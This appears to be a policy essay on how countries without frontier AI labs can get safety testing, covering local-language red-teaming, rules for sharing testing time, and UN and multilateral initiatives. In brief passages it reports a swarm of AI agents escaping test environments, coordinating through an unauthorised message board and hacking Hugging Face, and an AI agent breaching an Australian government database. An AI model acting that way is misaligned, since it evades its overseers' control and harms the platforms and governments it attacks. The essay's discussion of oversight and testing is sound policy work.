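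Local people also know what to look for. The Forum describes a red-teaming challenge in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries. They tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages and succeeded more than 1,000 times, exposing geographic, ethnic and gender biases. Because the participants were trying to make the models fail, the total doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see such a stereotype. But the results suggest that a tester in San Francisco using a translated list of American stereotypes would have missed many of them.

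For example, Dias points out that a widely used bias test covers race, gender, religion and several other characteristics but leaves out caste. A model could get a perfect score and still treat Indians differently because of their caste. Besides translating the questions into seven Indian languages, evaluators in India had to revise them, have people check them and develop new ways of scoring the answers.

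The UN panel concludes that countries should test AI systems with questions written together with native speakers. The panel says in its November brief that testing in local languages shows where AI systems "fall short or are unsafe", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). It also argues that countries need not depend on frontier models, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. A country that adapts a smaller open model will still have to test it, and will probably find even fewer foreign test results it can use.

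Each particular service needs local testing, even in the United States. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that were using AI with 16 specialist testers. Dias reports that the project showed how far a test depends on what the system is for, since the acceptable error rate can be very different for a medical tool and a customer service chatbot. An American hospital cannot tell from an American evaluation of a model whether its own triage system works. The supervisor with five banks has the same problem with the banks' fraud screens, but an American hospital can more easily find a tester to hire.

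### Why so little testing happens locally

Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. Many saw a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run large models, are in the United States. Renting them through Google's cloud costs about $500 to $64,000 a month. Trained people are also scarce, and many leave for better pay abroad.

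Public budgets are small. Dias puts India's initial allocation at roughly $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million, compared with $65 million for Britain's institute and $36.5 million for Canada's in 2025. These comparisons are rough at best, since Dias puts the American institute's figure at $82 million and Sexton puts it at $15 million.

Developing countries face obstacles besides a lack of money. Most have no law that requires AI assurance, and one interviewee said that the companies that pay for it mainly do so to satisfy foreign clients and European rules. Strict data protection laws can make it hard to use real local data in a test. Governments may also worry about retaliation. The EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs, and a country that relies on foreign aid could be much less willing than the EU to risk them. The poorest countries understandably put hunger and violence ahead of AI assurance.

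Some AI evaluations need little hardware, so the shortage of it can be overstated. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for one study, and a South African team tested language models without outside funding. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans ran on a single consumer-grade processor. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise and authority, rather than hardware, kept the hospitals from running such a study.

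The Network's own tests had a similar division of labour. In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's staff checked and analysed the responses in Kiswahili. In the agent test, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and designed the scoring. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

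Singapore has the equipment and Kenya knows about Kenyan fraud, so together they produced a better test than either could have alone. But if Singapore has other priorities when a lab releases its next model, Kenya will have ten good tasks and perhaps no way to run them. Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. They also want long-term funding for institutions instead of grants for single projects. These changes would make joint tests slower and more expensive, but countries would keep some ability to test models afterwards.

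Dias recommends that governments in developing economies decide which AI risks matter most at home, choose tests that suit those risks, invest in people and computing power, set rules or standards for assurance, and cooperate with other countries. Where testing a model directly is too difficult, Dias suggests that they start by examining the procedures of the organisations that build or use it.

A bank supervisor could start inspecting procedures now, since that is already a large part of the job. But a well-run bank can still have a bad fraud screen. To find out whether the screen blocks honest payments from one region, someone has to run past payments through it and look at the mistakes. That takes the bank's records and a few people who know the country, but not early access to a frontier model or much computing power. It may be the cheapest useful test available to the supervisor, and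 a foreign institute is unlikely to do it.

### Secret, late or interested results

A good foreign test doesn't help a state that never sees it. According to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, the UN panel warned in July 2026 that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", apart from some disclosures required by law. The panel also found that developers and testers increasingly keep their test questions private. They have good reason to, because a lab could spoil the test by training a model on published questions, and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves.

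The secrecy hampers multilingual testing most. The Forum notes that American arms and export rules may limit who can see the questions in a weapons test, and that each additional translator or translation service could leak them. A Kenyan microbiologist who speaks Kiswahili might be ideal for checking such a test but be unable to get permission to read it.

The Network's results on ordinary harms are also of little use to customers. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual test but do not say which one got which score. In Kiswahili, the gap between them was sometimes 31 points, but a Kenyan bank could not use the report to choose the safer model. The aim was to improve methods, and anonymity may well have made it easier for so many governments to agree on a report.

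Test results can also arrive too late, depending on their use. A test published two months after a model's release can still help a bank decide whether to buy the model, but not a bank that criminals are already attacking with it. Adan and colleagues found that none of the African projects had documented access to a model before release, so all their evidence came too late to affect the lab's decision to release it. They also found no published joint test by the Network after the one in July 2025. The Network has therefore published no joint findings on Mythos or any later model, although individual members such as Britain have published their own.

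A state also has to consider the testing government's interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in a statement about the Network that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". In the same sentence, NIST promised support for "gold-standard measurement science", and there is no evidence that CAISI has altered a result to suit American companies. But the United States gains when its labs sell more models abroad, and it could also gain from an unusually harsh report on a Chinese competitor. China has the same incentives in reverse. A careful reader would trust either government more when its findings went against its own interests.

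Local testers can have conflicts of interest too. Adan and colleagues describe an African research group, Masakhane, that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly with free credits from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, but a group that needs more credits has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The best protection against a conflict of interest, whether the tester is foreign or local, is a second tester who can repeat the work. In the cyber part of the 2025 agent test, the British, Australian and EU bodies ran the same two open-weight models with a common set-up and then varied the settings. Anyone with the skills and computing power can check results on an open-weight model this way, but they need permission to do so on a closed model.

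### Which findings travel

The table assumes that the state can see the foreign result and knows which version of the model it concerns.

| Finding | Does it travel? | What a state can take from abroad | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capability, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | Yes, especially if the answer is that it can | The result itself | How exposed local targets are, and how much the model adds to what local attackers can already do |
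| Strength of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses to help with fraud | In part | Known weaknesses, and results in any shared language where people have checked the grading | Whether the safeguards hold in its own languages and in the products on sale there |
| Use in a particular service, such as a bank's fraud screen | Hardly at all, so the state must test locally | Methods, free software and ideas about what might go wrong | How often the service fails with local customers, laws and payment systems |

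## What would count as a fair distribution of assurance?

A small state can reuse most existing findings about what a model is capable of, but somebody still has to test the local fraud screen and the safeguards in the local language. Few people can do this work, and an international body would never employ enough of them to satisfy all its members, so it would have to decide whom to serve first. States disagree about what would make that decision fair, but they have less to disagree about than it seems, because any number of states can share some parts of assurance without using them up.

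### What runs out and what doesn't

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can stop others from benefiting. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how well the idea fits AI. It fits the safety that results from testing and repairs well. When a lab repairs a safeguard that would have let novices make a pathogen, everyone is slightly safer, including people in countries that didn't pay for the test. The lab bears the full cost of careful testing but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably test too little, and each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. This is the standard argument for public funding and international agreements.

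A published test result is also a public good, so nobody needs a rule for dividing it. Everyone should get it at the same time.

Producing the result, by contrast, takes skilled people, computing power and research money, which Blomquist and colleagues note are scarce and can be withheld by their owners. A tester who spends this week on Telugu can't also spend it on Kiswahili. Giving Kenya a copy of a restricted model doesn't take away Britain's, but every extra holder makes theft a little likelier, and everyone bears that risk. A secret finding is free to copy, but governments may share it only with a few allies, which makes it what economists call a club good, like an academic journal that only subscribers can read.

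Outsiders often need less information than the club's members get. The supervisor with five banks needs to know that a model's safeguards fail and what the banks should do about it, but not the exact prompt that defeats the safeguards.

How people produce a public good also affects where the money should go. For some goods, only the best effort counts. One good demonstration in London that a model can carry out a cyberattack informs everyone, so it makes sense to concentrate the best testers on that job. Responding to cyberattacks is more like disease control, where the country with the weakest surveillance can endanger all the others. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*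 (2026). Attackers could take over computers in a country without a team and use them against banks anywhere.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that calling safety a "global public good" makes it everyone's responsibility, which may make it easier for labs and host states to forget that it is mainly theirs. Climate negotiators had a similar problem and settled on "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every country has duties but some have much heavier ones. Two coalitions of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked for the same principle to apply to AI in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

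### A hundred testing days

Suppose an international body has 100 testing days to give out this year, and a useful local test takes 10 days. The body has three members. State A has 20 million users of frontier models and its own institute, and pays 80% of the body's budget. State B has 100 million users and no institute, and pays 20%. State C has 300,000 users and no institute, and pays nothing. The table shows the days each state would get under five rules, with the number of complete tests in brackets.

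| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 (3) | 33.3 (3) | 33.3 (3) |
| Shares by number of users | 16.6 (1) | 83.1 (8) | 0.2 (0) |
| Equal shares for states without an institute | 0 (0) | 50 (5) | 50 (5) |
| Shares by contribution | 80 (8) | 20 (2) | 0 (0) |
| 15 days for everyone, the rest by users | 24.1 (2) | 60.7 (6) | 15.1 (1) |

The argument for equal shares is that states are equals in law and each government answers for its own people. The rule is also hard to cheat, because it only requires counting states. But B has more than 300 times as many users as C and gets the same three tests. Equal shares also become too small to use in a large body. If all 193 UN members divided the 100 days equally, each would get about half a day, which is not enough to finish a test.

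Giving priority to the most exposed states follows from the purpose of testing, which is to prevent harm. If exposure means the number of users, B gets eight tests and C gets about two hours of one team's time. Testing a model in a language takes about as long whether 300,000 people speak it or 100 million, so two hours is useless to C, and any rule based only on the number of people will leave small states with too little time for a test.

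Counting users also favours rich countries. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that between April and June 2026, generative AI reached 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North but only 16.2% in the South. About two billion people were still offline. Somebody who has never used a chatbot can still lose money when criminals attack a bank, or catch a disease that a chatbot helped to create. If C's only large hospital and all its banks rent the same model, C may well be the most exposed of the three states. A better measure would include dependence and weak defences, though governments would argue about it.

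A has an institute, so an extra testing day adds relatively little to what A knows, while B and C would otherwise have no tests. This is a strong argument, based on need, for helping the states with the least capacity. But A pays for 80 days and gets none. If A left and stopped paying, the body could afford only 20 days, enough for one test each in B and C. The rule also gives B a reason never to build an institute. Some governments have too few staff to act on the results, so part of the help would have to be training.

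Supporters of shares by contribution can cite that threat to leave, because a body that disappoints its main funder may not survive. But under their rule, the state that needs tests least gets eight. A might as well spend the money on its own institute, and C would have no reason to join.

The rule also counts only money as a contribution, but Kenya's staff supplied the Network with fraud tasks and people who could judge answers in Kiswahili. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both tied their claims to a role in AI to the minerals they produce. It would be more sensible to use contribution to decide who pays, and some other principle to decide how assurance is shared. Many countries run public hospitals this way, charging people according to their income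 and treating them according to their illness. The campaigners' idea of differentiated responsibilities supports this approach, since the states and companies that profit most from frontier models also create most of the risk.

The case for a guaranteed minimum is that a share below a certain size is worthless. With a minimum of 15 days, C gets one complete test and B still gets six, two fewer than if the days were divided by number of users alone. A five-day minimum would give C 5.2 days, which is too short to finish a test, so the body should base the minimum on how long a useful test takes.

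This looks like the most defensible of the five rules. Its obvious flaw is that it also gives A 15 days that A hardly needs. Perhaps A would not contribute money without them. Even so, A would be paying for more than three times the testing it received. It would do so only if it valued what testers found in B and C, and it might, because an attacker in A can use B's language to get around a safeguard.

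The minimum would also take a lot of testing time in the real world. About 155 states have no institute and aren't covered by the EU's AI Office. One ten-day test for each of them would take 1,550 days, more than fifteen times the testing time budgeted in the example, and the tests would be out of date once the lab changed the model. The body could save much of that time by testing once for each language or widely sold product instead of once for each government. Several East African countries could use the same published test in Kiswahili, though they would still have to check their own hospitals and payment systems.

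### Arguments for keeping testing narrow

All five rules assume that assurance should be spread widely. The most common objection is the risk of leaks. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that wider access to AI can put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer also helps people build more powerful ones. For example, a method for seeing inside a model can help both a safety tester and a rival developer.

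This is a strong argument against giving every member a restricted model or the full details of a weapons test, but it has little force against providing most of what C needs. Testers can examine a fraud screen using the product that C's banks already rent, and they can warn a supervisor about an incident without handing over a model. For tests that need deeper access, the body's own staff could work on C's behalf under whatever safeguards the lab requires, so C wouldn't need access to the model itself.

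A harder objection is that good testers are rare and may do the most good close to the labs. For example, Britain's institute found weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI's repairs protected users in every country, including those with no testers. On this view, the body should spend all 100 days helping to find such flaws before release, which would help C more than 15 days of its own.

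The objection is probably right about dangerous capabilities, up to a point. But testing for those capabilities and local testing often need different people. Having a teacher in Nairobi check whether a model's answers in Kiswahili are acceptable doesn't take a virologist away from a team in London. Local testing can also find flaws that matter everywhere, since a lab that learns of a weak safeguard in one language can repair it for all its customers. So the objection is a good reason to reserve much of the budget for central testing, but it doesn't help the body decide how to divide the rest.

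A distribution that is fair between states may still be unfair to the people in them. A government could hide a bad result to protect a company it owns, spend its testing days on the official language and ignore minority languages, or do nothing. Boechat cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that 83% of its members have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. If governments with money and staff often do not require an assessment, there is little guarantee that poorer ones would make good use of a testing allowance.

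A body could reduce this problem by publishing results unless there is a security reason not to, and by letting hospitals, universities and consumer groups apply for some of a country's days. Governments may resist both ideas. But excluding a state because it has a bad government would punish people whom that government already fails to protect and who can't buy an evaluation from anyone else.

### Why would host states share?

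In practice, the body in the example would need labs and host states to give it access for its testing days, and they would want a reason. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sorted the reasons for sharing AI's benefits into three groups. They had in mind benefits such as computing power, access to models and a share of the profits, so it isn't obvious that the same reasons apply to safety.

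One group of arguments for sharing AI's benefits concerns growth. AI could make poor countries richer, improve their hospitals and schools, and help compensate workers whose jobs it takes. Safety testing contributes to this only indirectly, when banks or clinics adopt a tool because testing gives them reason to trust it. However, shared testing largely avoids an objection that Dennis and colleagues consider, that benefit sharing is redundant because companies already sell AI almost everywhere. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by January 2025, but the ability to check them has spread much more slowly.

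Self-determination is a better fit. Dennis and colleagues worry that countries without advanced AI will struggle to regulate foreign-built systems that their citizens use. A state that can test such a system has at least some basis for rejecting it. But if it relies on finished reports from a host state, the host can stop sending them, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around such help may end up more vulnerable than before. Training local testers is slower, but the state keeps that training even if the host withdraws its help.

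The third group of motives is geopolitical, and these are the most likely to lead a host state to share. Sharing can make everyone safer, win allies, persuade countries to adopt common standards and discourage reckless races. Dennis and colleagues show that even rivals can share safety information, using the example of the United States giving other governments, including China's, its tracking data on objects in space so that satellites don't collide. The United States benefits directly, since debris from a Chinese collision could hit American satellites.

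That precedent supports sharing warnings more than sharing findings. Telling China that two satellites are about to collide doesn't help it attack one, but telling every government exactly how a model's safeguards fail might help somebody use the model in an attack, at least until the lab has repaired them. Warnings about incidents already under way are more like the satellite data, and host states might agree to share these warnings first.

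A government could also easily use safety assurance to win allies, for example by offering early test results in return for a vote at the UN or a promise not to buy Chinese models. Dennis and colleagues discuss making benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, on the model of Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered nuclear technology for peaceful use. They also list coercion among the dangers. Requiring countries to join makes some sense for a benefit like cheap computing power, but much less for a safety warning, because if a country that hasn't signed isn't warned, harm can spread from there to the countries that have.

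### A share and a say

In September 2026, most of the governments that would receive assurance talked about issues other than assurance. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the opening debate of the UN General Assembly, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

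Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told that meeting that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace and restricted the others, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. He said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so the decisions could not belong to "a handful of companies or capitals", as Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China is setting up, so it has some interest in criticising American control.

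The warning is still fair. Suppose an international body let companies sell only models that had passed its tests, and only the United States, China and Britain had the staff to run those tests. A Pakistani developer would then need approval from a foreign competitor's government. Some gatekeeping is the purpose of restricting a model that can break into banks, but Pakistan's complaint is strongest where the gatekeepers won't say what the rules are or let anyone else help write them.

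Other developing countries made similar demands. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix quote Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, who wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" and later called for a power to cut off a model in an emergency. South Africa wanted an African role in making the rules, and Türkiye wanted a UN convention.

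Several governments were more interested in getting the technology. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. South Korea, which has an institute, proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was impatient with the emphasis on danger, saying "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation in advance. Developing countries therefore don't share a position on AI safety, and a body that claimed to speak for all of them would be misrepresenting them.

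None of the eleven national positions that Jahangir and Hendrix collected includes a request for safety testing. But President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN General Assembly that countries should build the capacity to audit models instead of depending on a few private companies, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted secure channels for sharing news of threats. Perhaps ministers from poorer countries reasonably put electricity and hospitals ahead of evaluations. A lab also gives up less by helping a government test a model than by letting it vote on the release.

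Help with testing would give states a share of assurance, which is fair if they get enough testing, results and warnings to protect people. A vote would give them a say in assurance, which is fair if they help decide what the testers look for, how much risk is acceptable and who gets served first. A state could have one without the other. C could receive its 15 days but find that A had chosen the test, perhaps one for cyber risks when the main worry was C's hospital. C could also have an equal vote at the UN but no testers.

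Giving states a say doesn't automatically give them a fair share either. Suppose each of the three states votes for whichever rule gives it more days. If votes are weighted by money, A gets its way and C gets nothing. If they are weighted by users, B gets its way and C gets nothing usable. One vote each seems fairer, but then a majority would vote to replace each of three rules with another. B and C would replace equal shares with help only for states without an institute, A and B would replace that with the 15-day minimum, and A and C would return to equal shares.

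Real governments would bargain, and in a body with 190 members, small states would soon see that equal shares gave them only half a day each. Still, a guaranteed minimum would be safer in the founding agreement than in an annual vote, so it matters who helps write that agreement. Many governments would be new to the subject. According to allAfrica, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

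## What have the UN and groups of governments agreed or proposed?

No founding agreement for an international testing body exists yet. By the start of December 2026, governments had a network of technical institutes, a scientific panel and an annual conference at the UN, two declarations from the autumn, a summit in Barbados and a Chinese plan for a new organisation. These offer states without frontier labs many chances to speak, some training and perhaps a public library of test results. None of them gives these states a right, enforceable against a lab or a host state, to test a model.

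### The Network

The Network already does some of what an international testing body would do. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their AI institutes, and the ten founding members first met in San Francisco that November. They gave themselves four tasks: research into the risks of advanced AI, common ways of testing it, shared guidance on interpreting the tests, and "inclusion", which meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

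The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025. By then, Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The network's new name, which includes "Measurement, Evaluation and Science", is probably more accurate, because the members' joint tests were mostly experiments in how to measure models.

A state outside the Network can read its guidance and download the free testing software that several members use. It can't order a test, because the testers and the agreements with labs belong to individual members. Membership doesn't give a state access to models either, as Japan and Kenya found with Mythos.

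There is still a case for building on the Network, because its members have worked out how to divide up a test and check each other's grading, which a new organisation would have to learn again. The difficulty is membership. The United States is a founding member and China is not, although China now has its own institute. The American institute might share less with the Network if China joined, but many developing countries would see the Network as an American club if China were kept out.

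### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but the UN has no testers. In 2025 its General Assembly created two institutions for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

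The panel's 40 experts assess other people's research. They don't test models and have no power to demand data from a lab, so they presumably depend, as government experts do, on what developers choose to share. The promise to give every country the same evidence is therefore a modest one, because that evidence may be thin.

The panel's shorter briefs may be more useful to a small state than its main report. In September it published a brief on that summer's attack on Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and then hacked the platform. A bank supervisor could learn a good deal from this about what to look for, but the brief appeared about two months after the attack, too late to serve as a warning.

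The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities, and the sessions also covered AI's opportunities and the gaps between countries, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). About 170 countries took part, too many to settle in two days how much testing is enough.

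After co-leading the Dialogue's work on safety, Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, wrote *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They believe that labs should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. But they recognise the constraints of working through the UN, so they concentrate on steps it could take immediately.

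They first want a formal channel between the panel and the Dialogue, ready before May 2027. The scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them currently have no structured way to talk to each other. The channel would cost very little and might stop governments from negotiating about outdated models.

They also want a common safety baseline built from existing documents, including a G7 code of conduct, the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, and technical standards. Labs currently mean different things by "High" risk, so a shared vocabulary would help outside states compare them. But the baseline would inherit the gaps in those documents, and labs wrote many of their commitments in language that leaves the hard decisions to themselves.

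Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, so that governments and researchers with little money can attend the meeting. The fund wouldn't pay for model testing in the delegates' home countries.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's last proposal is fairly practical. They suggest that a few countries jointly run a regulatory sandbox for AI and share what they learn. A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, and financial regulators already run some of these across borders. The supervisor with five banks could join neighbours whose banks rent the same fraud screen and split the work of testing it. The vendor would have to cooperate, but it has a product to sell, and nobody would need to hand over an unreleased model. The sandbox would not reveal much about whether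 the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon.

All of this remains a set of requests from two well-placed people. The Dialogue itself has promised no country a test.

### The Call for Control

In September a group of governments led by Norway and Finland went further and raised the possibility of a new international institution. Their short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests.

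The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release, and for independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access to assess risks". They ask governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

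The request about "trusted evaluation" is the most direct reference in any of these initiatives to assurance for states without labs. It is slightly odd, since the governments making the request are among those that would have to fulfil it. Singapore, Canada, Australia, Germany and the EU all signed the statement and have institutes. Any of them could begin by offering a few tests a year to a country without one, but the statement includes no such offer and no funding.

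Convening states when a model crosses an agreed threshold would have been useful in 2026. When Mythos turned out to be able to break into every major operating system, foreign governments had no agreed occasion to meet and ask what the lab and the host state planned to do. But someone has to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and the people best able to do that currently work for the lab or for the American agencies whose own threshold is classified. An institution that relied on them to report the crossing could convene states only if they chose to report it.

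The first list of signatories to the statement, published on 21 September, had leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. By 20 November, according to Global Issues, the signatories were the Commission and 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's members. The original signatories included half of the Network's founders (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU), so the statement's supporters have some technical expertise.

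No host state backs it. Stanciuc noted on 22 September that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Some of the 11 later signatories could come from that list, although a signature from the United States or China would have been major news. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

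The statement is not binding, and it commits signatories only to "explore" an institution, which a government could do by holding a seminar. But international organisations often begin with a vague text that a few governments then spend years making more precise. The signatories also named verification as one of the institution's tasks, which is more than Guterres's envoy would promise two months later in Barbados.

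### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November France persuaded governments and companies to sign a text that the French presidency (the Élysée) published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government published as a declaration. An earlier Paris summit produced a separate statement in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries signed that statement, including China and India but not the United States or Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

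The number of signatories depends on the date. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the nine governments that signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 17 states on 20 November. Three days later, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government (allAfrica, 2026). The most likely explanation is that governments kept signing after the ceremony. However, Macron was counting leaders, and Finland's president and prime minister had both signed the September statement, so 18 leaders might not mean 18 countries.

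Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed on the first day, as did smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs did not. The number of companies rose only from nine to 11 over the same two weeks, so most of these must still have been absent at the end of November. Neither host state was among the first nine governments to sign. A state without a lab that relied on the declaration would therefore have promises from two of the most important American labs, but not from the US government, which can forbid the labs to keep them.

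The promise to publish evaluation results is the most valuable part of the declaration for a state without frontier labs. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold methods for attacking a model's safeguards, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The signatories also recognised that the Network could help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

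The Network did not reveal which model got which score in its ten-language test. A standard format could fix this by requiring the model's name and version, the languages, the date and the number of attempts. The supervisor could then look up a model before the banks bought it, instead of searching through reports from a dozen institutes and companies.

What the repository contains will depend on what the signatories treat as sensitive. A working method for defeating a safeguard is sensitive and should stay out of a public repository. Publishing the fact that a safeguard fails in Kiswahili is much less dangerous, but a company might call it commercially sensitive, and a government that had just approved the model might agree. The declaration has no rule for deciding such cases, sets no deadline for the repository, and does not say who will run it or pay for it.

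The promise about access is weaker. Developers committed to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing arrangements weakens the promise most, because under those arrangements most governments have to wait until the product goes on sale.

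To test the promise, suppose Sierra Leone's government asked Anthropic for two weeks with an unreleased model to check how it handled Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. Anthropic could reply that the proposed testers were not qualified, that the request was out of proportion to the risk, or that its arrangements with the American and British institutes were enough. Any of these reasons might be sound, but nobody would be responsible for judging them, and Sierra Leone would have nowhere to appeal.

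The declaration's third subject is warnings. The signatories want rapid alert systems, built on existing ones for cybersecurity, and they want to classify incidents in the same way. But they committed only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation "would help, and what its scope could be".

Australia's experience makes that caution hard to defend. In September, on the day of the Security Council's meeting on AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Information Age reported in November that the breach had happened in June and that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Australia is a rich American ally with an AI institute and is a founding member of the Network, yet it waited about three months to hear about an attack on its own system. A country with no institute would be unlikely to hear at all.

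In the declaration, governments also recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. If a foreign model damaged one of the five banks, such a law might help the bank recover its losses. It could also give labs a financial reason to test more carefully. However, the declaration leaves it to each country to write any such law.

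### Bridgetown

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and organisers also expected Chinese experts to attend. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome, so the summit could produce appeals and offers but no agreement between states.

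Its main result was an appeal for a common framework for managing AI risk. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments to develop one "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". At the close of the summit he asked them, more cautiously, to "begin discussions". A year is very little time for the UN. Guterres was also due to leave office at the end of December, and governments had not yet chosen his successor, who will have to decide whether to keep pressing for the deadline.

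The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country implement them. That describes well what a state without a lab needs. But Gill lowered expectations before the summit, saying that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure.

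A framework of that kind could help a government write a law or train its officials, but it would not oblige Anthropic to answer those officials' questions. Independent oversight is also hard to reconcile with having no regulation, because an overseer who finds something wrong needs someone with the power to act on it. Perhaps Guterres hopes to get the framework accepted first and argue about powers later, which may be the only order the United States would tolerate.

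Participants also supported the campaign for human control of frontier models. Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The proposal began with a largely European group and has, in effect, gained a Caribbean host and the UN's backing, so critics may find it harder to dismiss it as a European project.

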